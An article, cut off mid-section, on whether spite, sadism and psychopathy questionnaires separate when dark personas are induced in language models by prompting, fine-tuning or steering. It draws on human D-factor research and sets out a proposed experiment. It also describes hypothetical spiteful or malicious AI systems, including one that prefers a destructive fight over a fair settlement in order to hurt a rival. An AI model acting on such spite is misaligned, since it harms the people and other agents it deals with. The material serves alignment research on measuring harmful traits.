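# Whether induced model personas distinguish spite, sadism and psychopathy or collapse into one dark factor

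## Spite, sadism and psychopathy, and the questionnaires that measure them

Spite, sadism and psychopathy are personality traits that make a person more likely to harm others. Psychologists group them with other "dark" traits, including narcissism (self-importance and a sense of entitlement) and Machiavellianism (the strategic manipulation of others for personal gain). Psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism form the Dark Triad, a term Paulhus and Williams coined in 2002. Adding sadism makes the Dark Tetrad. People have these traits to varying degrees, and much of the research is on students and other ordinary adults rather than prisoners or patients. Researchers usually measure the traits with questionnaires, in which respondents rate statements on a scale such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

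Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models after pushing them towards a dark trait. The question is whether making a model spiteful raises only its spite score or also its sadism and psychopathy scores. In people, the dark traits tend to go together, and some psychologists attribute this to a common core, the D factor. Whether a model's scores also rise together depends partly on the model and partly on how well the questionnaires distinguish the traits.

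### One harm, three motives

Suppose an office worker has the chance to ruin a colleague's project. A spiteful worker ruins it even though it costs her a bonus. A sadistic worker ruins it because he enjoys the colleague's distress. A psychopathic worker ruins it to help himself get promoted, or on a whim, and does not care who gets hurt.

The damage is the same in each case, so to identify the motive an observer has to consider how each worker would act in different circumstances. If sabotage would also hurt the saboteur, the psychopathic worker has a good reason to stop, while the spiteful worker may go ahead. If the colleague doesn't care about the project, the sadistic worker loses his reward, but the spiteful worker may still be content to see it wrecked.

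*The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness* (Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues, 2014) takes a strict definition of spite from evolutionary biology and economics, under which a spiteful act must harm both the other person and the person who commits it. Its example from game theory is a player who would rather receive $4 while the other player gets $1 than have both receive $5. If the player values an outcome at her own payoff minus *w* times the other player's payoff, the unequal split is worth 4 − *w* and the equal split 5 − 5*w*, so she prefers the unequal split when *w* is greater than 1/4. A player with *w* = 0 considers only her own payoff and takes the $5.

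Some researchers count an act as spite even if the person doing it loses nothing. Marcus and colleagues describe a bidding experiment in which Kimbrough and Reiss counted it as spite when a bidder pushed up an opponent's price at no risk to himself. About a quarter of the participants did so consistently. A definition that covers both cases is willingness to harm someone else at a loss to oneself or for no gain.

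Sadism is enjoyment of another's suffering, and "everyday sadism" is its non-clinical form. *Screening for Dark Personalities*, the paper that introduced a questionnaire for the Dark Tetrad, counts pleasure in merely watching suffering as part of sadism. A sadist therefore need not sacrifice anything, or even do anything. The essay *What is malevolence?*, which reviews dark traits for their bearing on the long-term future, cites experimental evidence that sadistic people care whether the victim's suffering is real.

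Psychopathy combines callousness and lack of remorse with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. *Articulating the Heart of Darkness* (Lasko, 2021), a doctoral dissertation on psychopathy and sadism, describes a long dispute among psychologists over whether antisocial behaviour is integral to the trait or a by-product of callousness and manipulativeness. On either view, a psychopathic person is indifferent to suffering and may use cruelty as a means to an end, whereas a sadistic person values the cruelty itself.

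The definitions still overlap. A worker who gives up a bonus to watch a colleague cry is both spiteful and sadistic, and he could hardly enjoy it without some of the callousness that defines psychopathy. Vengefulness also overlaps with spite. *What is malevolence?* distinguishes the two because people can take revenge without losing anything, and a spiteful person need not believe that the victim deserves it.

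### The scales

The table lists the main questionnaires, with one item from each in paraphrase.

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Items | An item in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitefulness Scale | Spite | 17 | I would pay a little to see a disliked classmate fail an exam |
| Short Sadistic Impulse Scale (SSIS) | Sadism | 10 | It would be a thrill to hurt people |
| Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (LSRP) | Psychopathy | 26 | If I can get away with something, it is right for me |
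| Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (SRP-III), shortened | Psychopathy | 34 | I am frequently rude |
| Short Dark Triad (SD3) | Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy | 27, nine per trait | People who cross me come to regret it |
| Short Dark Tetrad (SD4) | The same three traits and sadism | 28, seven per trait | I like watching violent sport |
| D16 | The D factor | 16 | Watching someone suffer is hard for me (reverse-scored) |

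Marcus and colleagues built the Spitefulness Scale from 31 statements. Each describes an act or a wish that would harm another person and also make the respondent lose something, even if only a little time in a car park. They tested the statements on 946 students and 297 other adults, and kept the 17 that best separated more spiteful respondents from less spiteful ones. The respondent's own loss distinguishes these items from those on an ordinary aggression scale, where respondents may simply report hurting people who annoy them.

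O'Meara, Davies and Hammond introduced the main short sadism scale in *The Psychometric Properties and Utility of the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale (SSIS)* (2011). Some evidence links sadism scores to behavior. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) gave psychology students the SSIS and the SD3, then offered them a choice of tasks, one of which was killing insects. Students with higher sadism scores chose that task more often. The sample was small, with usable data from 71 people.

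The two psychopathy questionnaires divide the trait differently. The LSRP has 16 items for "primary" psychopathy, which is selfish and manipulative, and 10 for "secondary" psychopathy, which is impulsive and quick to anger. The shortened SRP-III has four parts: callous affect, interpersonal manipulation, erratic lifestyle and criminal tendencies. Two respondents may therefore get the same total score, one for coldness and the other for recklessness, although only the first closely resembles a sadist.

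Some studies approach sadism through empathy instead. The Affective and Cognitive Measure of Empathy (ACME), which Lasko gave to her participants alongside the sadism scales, has a subscale for affective dissonance, an inappropriate emotional response to other people, such as joy at their pain. This is close to everyday sadism, though a person can briefly enjoy a rival's misfortune without wanting to cause one. Ordinary low empathy, where another person's pain produces no feeling, is closer to psychopathy.

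### Items that could sit on two scales

The three traits overlap more in the questionnaire items than in their definitions. One statement on the Spitefulness Scale describes enjoying the failure of disliked people even when it hurts the respondent. The harm to the respondent makes it an item about spite, but the enjoyment would also qualify it for a sadism scale. The SSIS has an item about humiliating others to keep them in line, which someone could endorse without taking any pleasure in it, and another about becoming angry enough to want to hurt someone. Among the psychopathy questionnaires, the LSRP has an item about enjoying manipulating other people's feelings. The Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, a 58-item questionnaire that Lasko also used, has a statement about injuring people to see them in pain, which is almost the definition of sadism.

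The D16 has the same problem, although its designers wanted to measure the common core and had less need to keep the traits apart. *What is malevolence?* examines the answers of more than 37,000 people, nearly 17% of whom agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. The essay treats this item as the most relevant to sadism but notes that it is also spiteful, since the respondent accepts terrible harm to themselves. Another item, officially labelled as sadism, concerns discomfort at hurting people, but a person who feels no discomfort is callous and may not enjoy the hurting. About a fifth of respondents agreed with an item that the D16 shares with the Spitefulness Scale, about taking one punch so that a disliked person receives two.

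A model that had become spiteful but had not otherwise changed would still have reason to agree with a few statements on a sadism scale. Its spite and sadism scores would then rise together partly because of how the questionnaires are worded.

### Factor analysis and validity

Psychologists look for such overlap with factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many answers by a few unobserved variables, called factors. If people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with two others, a single factor may account for all three. An item's "loading" is the strength of its link to a factor, and an item that loads on two factors does not separate them.

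Marcus and colleagues found one dominant factor in their 31 spite items. The first four eigenvalues, which measure how much variation each factor accounts for, were 9.70, 2.47, 2.14 and 1.54. The first is almost four times the second, and a common rule of thumb treats a ratio above three as good enough for a single scale. But a single factor shows only that the items have something in common. That could be spite or general ill will, and the spite items alone can't show which.

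To settle that, researchers compare the scale with other scales. Convergent validity is evidence that a scale agrees with measures of related traits. Discriminant validity is evidence that it measures its own trait rather than a different one. Marcus and colleagues correlated spitefulness with the parts of the SRP-III. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Part of the SRP-III | Correlation with spitefulness, students | Correlation with spitefulness, other adults |
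|---|---|---|
| Callous affect | .65 | .71 |
| Interpersonal manipulation | .48 | .61 |
| Criminal tendencies | .53 | .50 |
| Erratic lifestyle | .22 | .43 |

Marcus and colleagues read the pattern as support for their scale because the correlations were large enough to confirm that the traits are related but too small for the traits to be identical. That is fair, but spite is only narrowly distinct from callousness. Their correlation of .71 in the adult sample means that the two scores share about half of their variance. Measurement error also tends to lower correlations, so the traits themselves may be closer than the scores suggest. On the other hand, every number came from self-report, and they acknowledge that relying on a single method can distort the results.

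*Screening for Dark Personalities* shows how researchers separated overlapping traits in one questionnaire. They began with 48 candidate items and tested successive versions on samples of 868, 999 and 660 people. Statements about physically hurting others loaded on both the sadism and psychopathy factors, so the researchers removed them. The remaining sadism items are mostly vicarious and concern violent sport, violent films and fist fights. With these items, the four factors separated reasonably well, and correlations between the subscales ranged from .20 to .51 in the last sample.

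The SD4 distinguishes sadism from psychopathy partly because it leaves out the direct cruelty that many people would think of first, so a low correlation between its subscales is to some extent a result of item selection. The SSIS keeps direct cruelty and overlaps more with psychopathy. Even among humans, the correlation between dark traits also depends on who answers the questionnaire. In the first sample, the typical correlation between factors was .45, and it fell to .27 among people under 25.

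*Screening for Dark Personalities* argues against merging sadism and psychopathy, which some psychologists favor. Lasko's first study also supports keeping them separate. She found four factors in the items of three sadism questionnaires and judged the structure independent of psychopathy. In her second study, participants played an online game in which they could take points from an opponent without gaining any themselves. The egocentric and antisocial parts of psychopathy predicted this aggression, but none of the four sadism factors did so overall.

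### Personas and how researchers induce them

A persona is a character with a set of traits that a language model has been made to express. The model learns from human writing, which contains many kinds of characters, including many villains, and it can write like any of them. Saying that a persona "enjoys" suffering describes what the character says and does, so a high sadism score is not evidence that the model feels anything.

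Researchers can induce a trait, or make a model express it, in three ways. The simplest is prompting, in which they instruct the model, for instance, to answer as someone who delights in others' pain. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. In steering, they change the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while it processes a text, and leave the weights as they are. After any of these, they can give the model the questionnaire one item at a time. If they induce one trait at a time and use every scale, they can see which scores change.

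The *Model Persona Research Agenda* gives a reason to expect several of these traits to appear together. It comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), an organisation that works to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering from powerful AI. CLR loosely defines latent personas as collections of correlated propensities, meaning traits that occur together in the model's training text. Training that rewards one trait may then bring out others that belong to the same character. If cruel characters in books and forum posts are usually callous and vindictive too, training a model towards sadism could raise all three traits. CLR presents this account as a useful approximation, and expects it to fit training on instructions and ordinary conversation better than reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

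### Why the difference matters for AI

CLR names sadism and spitefulness as examples of malicious traits, meaning traits that motivate an agent to create harm. It wants to understand how these traits emerge because it thinks an AI system with goals its developers did not intend could be much worse if it is malicious than if it is indifferent to people. An indifferent system could still destroy everything of value, but a malicious one might create suffering on purpose.

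The callous part of psychopathy resembles indifference, while spite and sadism are forms of malice. A questionnaire that doesn't separate psychopathy from spite and sadism would therefore obscure the distinction between indifference and malice, which is the one CLR cares about. Psychopathy is only a rough match for indifference, though, because it also includes recklessness and manipulation, and an indifferent AI system doesn't need to have either.

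Spite poses a further danger when several AI systems compete. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, an earlier CLR post, calls an agent spiteful if it has an intrinsic motive, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. The agent need not lose anything by acting on this motive, and the definition covers vengefulness and hatred of particular groups. The post argues that such a motive makes conflict more attractive, and the formula from the $4 example shows how. Suppose two systems must divide 100 units of a resource. A settlement gives each of them 50, while a fight destroys half the total and leaves the first system with 40 and the second with 10. If *w* = 0, the first system values the settlement at 50 and the fight at 40, so it settles. If *w* = 1/2, it values the settlement at 50 − 25 = 25 and the fight at 40 − 5 = 35, so it fights.

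The post suggests several ways training might produce spite. Developers may select systems by how far they outscore their rivals, which rewards harming the rivals, or they may train on human examples of pointless retaliation. Developers could change both practices fairly easily. According to the post, it is uncertain whether this would work on a misaligned system, and an AI system with a reputation for mildness might get worse deals from ruthless competitors, though this effect would probably be small. The post also calls for better tests for spite, because developers would need to distinguish an agent that punishes a cheat for sound reasons from one that enjoys doing it, and the two can look much alike.

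## Human studies of a common core behind dark traits

Psychiatrists have had trouble telling sadism apart from related disorders. In the late 1980s the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders, listed sadistic personality disorder in an appendix as a candidate for future editions. Later editions left it out because it looked too similar to antisocial and narcissistic personality disorder, as Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer (2023) explain in their review, *Sadism and Personality Disorders*.

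Researchers who study ordinary adults have faced the same problem with a longer list of traits, and some now treat them as versions of a single disposition.

### The D factor

Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed this disposition in *The Dark Core of Personality* (2018) and named it the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. In four studies with more than 2,500 participants, they examined nine traits: egoism, Machiavellianism, moral disengagement (a readiness to excuse one's own wrongdoing), narcissism, psychological entitlement, psychopathy, sadism, self-interest and spitefulness. They found a single general factor behind what these traits share.

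D is the tendency to maximise one's own utility while disregarding, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. "Utility" means anything a person wants, including money, status, excitement and pleasure. The beliefs might be that one is superior to other people, or that the victims are losers who deserve what they get.

The definition leaves room for different kinds of dark behaviour. A highly psychopathic person may hardly notice the harm he causes, a Machiavellian may notice and not care, and a sadist enjoys the harm itself. In the theory, each of these traits is a "flavored manifestation" of D. The theory's proponents compare D to *g*, the general factor of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even though some are better with words and others with shapes.

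Spite fits this definition awkwardly. On the strict view, a spiteful person accepts a loss in order to harm someone, which seems at odds with maximising her own utility. The theory can accommodate her if satisfaction at a rival's loss counts as utility. The player who took $4 so that her opponent would get only $1 is then maximising her utility, because her opponent's loss is worth more to her than the dollar she gives up. But if utility is defined this broadly, almost any deliberate harm fits the definition, so the case for D has to rest mainly on how people's answers correlate.

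### How the bifactor model works

Researchers usually test for D with a bifactor model, which splits each answer on a questionnaire into three parts:

answer = (general loading × D) + (specific loading × trait) + error

D influences the items on every scale. The "trait" in the equation influences only the items on its own scale, and the model assumes that it is uncorrelated with D and with the other specific factors. The error is whatever remains, such as the effect of a misread question.

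Suppose spite, sadism and psychopathy each have one item, with the invented loadings in the table below. Anna is one standard deviation above average on D and average on everything else. Ben is average on D but 1.5 standard deviations above average on the specific sadism factor. Ignoring error, the model predicts these answers, in standard deviations from the average.

| Item | General loading | Specific loading | Anna | Ben |
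|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | .6 | .3 | .6 | 0 |
| Sadism | .6 | .4 | .6 | .6 |
| Psychopathy | .7 | .2 | .7 | 0 |

Anna and Ben give the same answer to the sadism item for different reasons, and only the other two items show the difference.

Researchers cannot observe D directly, so they estimate the loadings from the correlations between items. Items on different scales have only D in common, so under the model their correlation is the product of their general loadings. For the sadism and psychopathy items, this is .6 × .7 = .42. Two sadism items with the loadings in the table also share the specific factor, so their correlation is higher, at (.6 × .6) + (.4 × .4) = .52. D accounts for .36 of the .52, or 69%. Psychologists call this percentage the explained common variance and use it to measure how saturated a trait is with D.

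The specific sadism factor is narrower than sadism in the ordinary sense. A cruel person's callousness mostly counts towards D, because callousness also raises scores on other dark scales. A small specific factor would therefore mean that the sadism scale adds little information once researchers know a person's D score, not that sadism is rare or mild.

### What remains of each trait without D

In *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core*, Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023) report that D accounts for almost all of Machiavellianism but leaves a substantial part of some forms of narcissism and entitlement unexplained. This is plausible, since a person can have a very high opinion of himself without wanting to hurt anyone.

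Psychopathy includes impulsiveness that is not part of D. Horsten and colleagues divide the trait into meanness, which belongs to D, and disinhibition, which includes poor planning and a need for immediate gratification. Disinhibition doesn't necessarily harm other people. Marcus and colleagues' results fit this division well, since spitefulness was more closely associated with the callous part of psychopathy than with an erratic lifestyle.

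Pleasure in hurting others is the obvious candidate for what sets sadism apart from the other dark traits. Lobbestael and colleagues cite a study in which the best-fitting model had a general factor for antagonism and a specific sadism factor for this pleasure. This is a difficulty for the theory of D, because Horsten and colleagues suggest that what makes a dark trait unique is its non-aversive part, meaning the part that isn't socially or ethically objectionable in itself. Pleasure in someone else's pain doesn't fit that description, though disinhibition can. If that pleasure forms a separate factor, D doesn't contain everything aversive about the dark traits.

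The definition of spite suggests that what remains of it after removing the common core would be a willingness to accept a loss in order to harm someone else. The Spitefulness Scale is badly suited to finding this because every item pairs the harm with a loss to the respondent, and factor analysis can't separate two things that always occur together. Researchers would need some items with only the harm and others in which the size of the respondent's loss varies.

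Researchers also disagree somewhat about how much the separate traits matter after accounting for D. Horsten and colleagues say the traits then have little or no power to predict aversive outcomes. Lobbestael and colleagues point out that even research favouring D has linked sadism and psychopathy to some outcomes, including insensitivity and aggression, beyond what D explains. These claims could both be true if the links are weak, but aggression is a significant exception for a theory in which D contains everything aversive.

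### How many traits it takes to measure D

If D is common to all dark traits, researchers should recover it from many different selections of them. Horsten and colleagues tested this on 1,676 members of a German online panel, aged 18 to 69, who answered 16 dark trait scales, including the Spitefulness Scale, the SSIS for sadism and the SD3 for the Dark Triad. They estimated D from all 16 scales, then from every combination of two to eleven scales (63,002 in total), and correlated each of these estimates with the 16-scale one.

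The median correlation was .96, but small sets were much less reliable. The table shows the 1st and 10th percentiles of the correlations across combinations.

| Scales combined | Number of combinations | Worst 1% | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | .52 | .60 |
| 3 | 560 | .63 | .79 |
| 4 | 1,820 | .72 | .86 |
| 5 | 4,368 | .86 | .90 |
| 6 | 8,008 | .90 | .93 |

The choice of scales hardly mattered when researchers used six or more, but it mattered a good deal with three or four, and the most popular sets fell below the median. The Dark Triad's common factor correlated .85 with full D, compared with a median of .86 for sets of three. Adding sadism to make the Dark Tetrad left the correlation at .85, although the median for sets of four was .90.

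Horsten and colleagues attribute this mainly to the SD3's narcissism items, which measure self-admiration more than hostility. When they replaced these with a scale that also covers rivalry, the correlation rose to .88 for both sets. Psychopathy did better, and one of the two best sets of three combined it with selfishness and a form of amoralism. Sets of four that included sadism had a median of .89, slightly lower than most.

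The lower figure for sadism may mean that more of it is distinct from the common core, but it may also reflect how few people admit to it. Lobbestael and colleagues report that only around 7% of students in one line of research described themselves as having everyday sadistic tendencies. When nearly everyone rejects a statement such as "Hurting people would be exciting", the answers vary little, which limits how strongly they can correlate with other measures.

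The correlations are also high partly because each smaller set consists of scales that the researchers also used to estimate full D, so the two estimates share many of the same answers. A set of eleven scales contains most of the full 16. The study shows that researchers can measure the common factor of these 16 scales with far fewer of them, but this would be true of many groups of correlated scales, so it can't show that the common factor is a real disposition.

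The Dark Triad result still affects how to read other research, because psychologists often look for a trait's unique effects by controlling for the rest of the Triad or Tetrad. If the core of these traits correlates .85 with D, it captures only about 72% of the variation in D (.85 squared). The other 28% may remain in the data, where it can be mistaken for a unique effect of the trait being studied.

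### Whether sadism and psychopathy are one trait

Psychopathy has the strongest link to sadism of the Dark Triad traits. Lobbestael and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which self-reported sadism correlated .58 with psychopathy, .43 to .46 with Machiavellianism and .26 to .27 with narcissism.

Lobbestael and colleagues describe research that tested whether sadism and psychopathy can be told apart. The researchers gave large community samples several questionnaires on the components of both traits and compared factor models. A model with one factor fitted the answers virtually as well as a model with two. The two traits also had similar correlations with other characteristics, positive with hostility, antagonism, impulsivity and a drive for dominance, and negative with empathy, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The researchers preferred the one-factor model because it is simpler.

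A two-factor model normally lets its factors correlate, and if their correlation is 1, it becomes a one-factor model. Almost identical fits therefore suggest a correlation close to 1, which is hard to reconcile with the .58 from the meta-analyses. Measurement error explains some of the gap. Psychologists correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no error. If both scales have a reliability of .80, the corrected correlation is .58/.80, or about .73, which is strong but still low enough for the two traits to be distinct.

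The choice of questionnaire may explain the rest. Lobbestael and colleagues found that correlations between sadism and psychopathy ranged from .21 to .78, depending on the scales. The same correction raises these figures to .26 and .98. Depending on the questionnaires used, a researcher could therefore conclude that the traits are barely related or that they are the same. Lobbestael and colleagues suspect that some of the overlap comes from similar items on different scales, and call for measures that separate the two traits better.

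The preference for one factor is also open to question. Horsten (2023), a doctoral dissertation on the common core of aversive traits, has as its epigraph William of Ockham's rule that one should never posit plurality without necessity. Simplicity is a good reason to choose between models that make the same predictions, but an indifferent person and a cruel one would behave differently if, say, the victim turned out not to mind. Questionnaires that rarely ask about such situations would give researchers little reason to posit two traits, even if there were two.

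Studies of behaviour give some support to a separate sadism trait. Sadism predicts how much people enjoy trolling others online, even when researchers control for the Dark Triad traits. Navas, Fernández-del-Río and Ramos-Villagrasa (2026), in *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality in the workplace*, cite an earlier study in which sadism explained harmful behaviour at work better than psychopathy, Machiavellianism or narcissism did. Neither result is decisive, because both studies compare sadism with the Dark Triad, and some of sadism's apparent effect could come from the part of D not measured by the Triad. In the study of workers, sadism and psychopathy also predicted slightly worse performance on people's main tasks, with similar coefficients (−.11 and −.14), while the coefficients for narcissism and Machiavellianism were positive.

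Other experiments blur the distinction between sadism and psychopathy because parts of psychopathy predicted responses expected of sadists. Buckels and colleagues had found that more sadistic students more often chose to kill insects. Two later studies with a simulated bug-grinding machine measured enjoyment, which is supposed to be what distinguishes sadists. Lobbestael and colleagues report that people in these studies who scored high on the coldhearted part of psychopathy felt more pleasure afterwards. Similarly, in Lasko's online game, parts of psychopathy predicted aggression but the sadism factors did not.

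In one of the bug-grinding studies, the researchers led some participants to dislike bugs and others to like them. Those led to dislike bugs killed more of them but did not enjoy it more. Counting harmful acts is therefore a poor way to measure sadism, and a study would have to record pleasure separately. Most of the evidence on sadism comes from self-reports.

The correlation between psychopathy and sadism depends heavily on how researchers measure them. In a meta-analysis of 19 samples with 5,161 male forensic patients, it was only .24, much lower than in community studies. Clinicians in nearly all of the forensic studies rated sexual sadism or looked for signs of it in the crimes, such as torture, rather than asking patients about everyday cruelty. The correlation may also be lower because offenders differ less from one another in psychopathy than the general public does. The higher correlation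 in community studies may be partly because the same person fills in both questionnaires.

### Other explanations of the common core

Some psychologists accept that dark traits share a core but think existing personality models already describe it. The HEXACO model has six broad dimensions, including Honesty-Humility. People who score low on this dimension are insincere, greedy and ready to exploit others. Hodson and colleagues concluded in *Is the Dark Triad Common Factor Distinct from Low Honesty-Humility?* (2018) that the common factor and low Honesty-Humility overlap almost completely, with up to 90% of their variance shared. Other psychologists equate the core with low Agreeableness, from the better-known Big Five model. People low in Agreeableness are cold and quarrelsome.

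The developers of D reply that it is broader than either low Honesty-Humility or low Agreeableness. In *Theoretical and Empirical Dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and Low Honesty-Humility* (2021), Horsten, Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig reported a correlation of .63 between D and low Honesty-Humility, or about 40% shared variance. This is much lower than 90%, perhaps partly because D covers more than the core of the Dark Triad. Horsten also includes a paper whose title describes Agreeableness and the common core as "functionally different constructs". Navas and colleagues, who did not develop the theory, agree with it about Honesty-Humility and note that dark personality better predicts aversive behaviour.

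The content of the scales gives another reason to doubt that low Honesty-Humility covers all dark traits. Navas and colleagues quote one Honesty-Humility item about being very nice to a disliked person in order to get something from them. A selfish person would agree with it, but a spiteful person might well prefer to be unpleasant and go without. Low Honesty-Humility describes people who harm others for gain better than it describes people who do so at a loss to themselves or for fun.

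This dispute is mostly about what to call the core. Spite, sadism and psychopathy would be no easier to distinguish if D turned out to be low Honesty-Humility.

A more technical objection is that bifactor models fit too easily. Horsten and colleagues' model of the 16 scales fitted well by the usual standards. Its RMSEA, a common measure of misfit, was .036, and researchers generally count values below about .05 as good. But the model is very flexible, because each of the 151 items has both a general and a specific loading. In total, it has 453 adjustable parameters.

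A stricter model would let D influence the items only through the traits. For example, D would make a person more sadistic, and sadism would raise all the answers on the sadism scale. The ratio of the general part to the specific part would then have to be the same for every item within a scale, and the model would need only 318 adjustable numbers. The bifactor model drops this requirement and uses 135 more numbers, which can fit real differences between items but can also fit accidents of wording or of the sample. A better fit for the bifactor model is therefore weak evidence that people's dark traits have this structure.

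Some evidence for D depends less on model fit. Horsten and colleagues cite earlier work in which small random subsets of items, drawn from many dark traits, correlated almost perfectly with the full measure. In another, longitudinal study, researchers estimated D without a trait's own items. This version of D predicted the trait's later level as well as the trait's own earlier score did. An overly flexible model would be unlikely to produce that result by chance. The result shows that the traits have something lasting in common, but it doesn't identify what that is.

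The common factor may reflect a lasting difference in how willing people are to say bad things about themselves. Nearly all items on dark-trait scales describe something undesirable. A frank respondent may admit to a little spite, cruelty and recklessness, while a guarded respondent denies everything. Their scores would differ on all the scales even if their characters were the same, and such differences would produce a general factor in a factor analysis.

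Reverse-scored items give the D questionnaires a partial safeguard, because they correct for people who agree with everything. Wang, Zhang and Xin (2022), in *Item Response Theory Analysis of the Dark Factor of Personality Scale*, note that about half of the items are reverse-scored, including eight of the 16 in the D16. Someone who strongly agrees with all 16 statements gets 5 points for each of the eight ordinary items and 1 for each reversed item, so they average 3, the middle of the scale.

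Reverse-scored items keep a habit of agreeing with statements from being mistaken for D, but they cannot stop people from consistently answering to seem good or bad. People who want to look good reject the cruel statements and accept the kind ones, so they get 1 point on every item. Someone who wanted to look wicked could just as easily get 5 on every item.

What counts as undesirable also depends on the respondents. When Wang and colleagues translated the 35-item version for Chinese students, they removed an item about greed because the Chinese word can be positive, as in greed for knowledge. After testing the translation on 762 students, they dropped four more items with poor statistical properties. The final 28 items measured D precisely at various levels, so the scale works outside Europe with some changes. These results don't show whether it measures the students' character or their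 willingness to admit undesirable traits.

Measures that are harder to fake could help show whether separate dark traits merge once people stop managing their image. Navas and colleagues measured dark traits with a science-fiction game in which 395 Spanish workers made decisions on a space base. The players' answers to the game's five items formed a single factor. However, the researchers had set out to build a brief measure with one factor, so the result cannot show that separate traits would merge.

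### The human benchmark

In people, a high score on one dark trait predicts higher scores on others, but by different amounts. Based on average correlations from meta-analysis, someone one standard deviation above the mean in sadism should be about .58 standard deviations above it in psychopathy, .45 in Machiavellianism and only .26 in narcissism. By Marcus and colleagues' figures, someone equally far above the mean in spite should be .65 to .71 standard deviations above it in the callous part of psychopathy.

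A language model that reproduced this pattern would score higher on all the dark scales, but narcissism would rise much less than the others. Psychopathy would remain partly distinct because it includes impulsivity. Sadism is harder to predict because researchers disagree about whether pleasure in cruelty makes it a separate trait from psychopathy. Equal rises in a model's sadism and psychopathy scores would not alone show that its personality structure is simpler than people's.

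## How inducing one trait at a time tests whether scales are distinct

People who score high on sadism usually have raised psychopathy scores too, and psychologists can't remove one trait to see what happens to the other. Researchers can come closer to that experiment with a language model by inducing one trait at a time.

### The experiment

An experiment on spite, sadism and psychopathy would have five steps.

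1. Choose a scale for each trait, such as the Spitefulness Scale, the SSIS and the LSRP. Convert all scores to the same range, say 1 to 5, with higher scores always meaning darker answers.
2. Give all three scales to the unmodified model many times. The average score on each scale is its baseline.
3. Induce spite and give the model all three scales again. Return to the unmodified model and do the same for sadism, then for psychopathy.
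4. Subtract each scale's baseline from the score that each persona gets on it.
5. Enter the nine changes in a trait-by-scale table, which has a row for each induced trait and a column for each scale.

Two papers score affective dissonance, the ACME subscale that covers joy at other people's pain, in opposite directions, which makes their results easy to misread. A high score means little of this joy in Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, and a lot of it in Berg and Lulla (2026), *Exploitation Without Deception*. Unmodified models averaged 4.64 out of 5 in the first paper, and an unmodified model scored 1.25 in the second, so the models are probably not very different.

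Repeated searches found no published study that induces spite, sadism and psychopathy one at a time and reports every scale for each persona. Lulla and colleagues come closest. They fine-tuned separate models towards Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy and gave each one all three SD3 scales, but they report no model for spite or sadism. In *Behind the Screen*, Weber, Rutinowski and Pauly (2024) used a 70-item Dark Factor test with separate scores for spitefulness, sadism and psychopathy, but the only dark persona they gave it to was a generally antagonistic one.

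Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, studied a related distinction between self-interest and intent to harm. Steering a model along the direction for a malevolent motive raised its ratings of both motives. However, the model was judging a whistleblower's motives rather than describing its own persona. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2026), in *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas*, list which traits naturally correlate under fine-tuning as a topic for future research.

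### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

The logic of the trait-by-scale table goes back to Campbell and Fiske (1959), who argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a test needs discriminant as well as convergent validity. Their classic example of a test without discriminant validity was a test of social intelligence. Its parts correlated only .23 to .31 with each other, no higher than they did with parts of a test of general mental alertness.

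Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one matrix. They set four requirements:

- Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero.
- That correlation should be higher than the correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method.
- It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
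- The traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever methods are used.

Measures often fail the third requirement. In one study that Campbell and Fiske re-examined, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and the two sets of ratings correlated .74. The courtesy ratings correlated only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children may have been rating how much they liked each other, which psychologists call a halo effect. Similarly, a model that has learned only that it is playing a villain could score high on spite, sadism and psychopathy alike.

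The trait-by-scale table contains changes in scores instead of correlations, but similar requirements apply. The matched cells, where the scale measures the induced trait, should be well above zero. Each should also be higher than the other cells in its row and column, after researchers adjust for differences in how strongly each persona and scale responds. To test the fourth requirement, researchers would repeat the experiment with another method of induction, or measure behaviour as well as questionnaire answers, and look for the same pattern.

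*Validation by the Multigroup-Multiscale Matrix* (Centra, 1969) is a precedent for changing the rows of the matrix. Centra compared how faculty, administrators and students at 17 colleges scored their institutions on several scales. He wanted the groups to agree, whereas researchers who induce different traits want the personas to differ.

Many tests of questionnaires on language models check only the matched cells, where the scale measures the induced trait. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) told models that they were assistants with a high or low level of a trait and counted how often the score for that trait moved in the intended direction. Their own test of the Dark Triad traits passed 83.3% of the time, and the SD3 passed 33.3%. A high pass rate is evidence that a test responds to the trait, but a model whose dark scores always rose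 and fell together could also get 100%.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has a similar weakness. Its evidence of discriminant validity is that the overall scale and all three facets distinguished a chatbot built to flatter from one built not to. This shows that the scale detects flattery, but not that its facets differ from one another.

### Three invented results

Suppose that the dark traits collapse completely, so that every persona raises every scale by 1.5 points.

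| Induced trait | Spite scale | Sadism scale | Psychopathy scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Sadism | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Psychopathy | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

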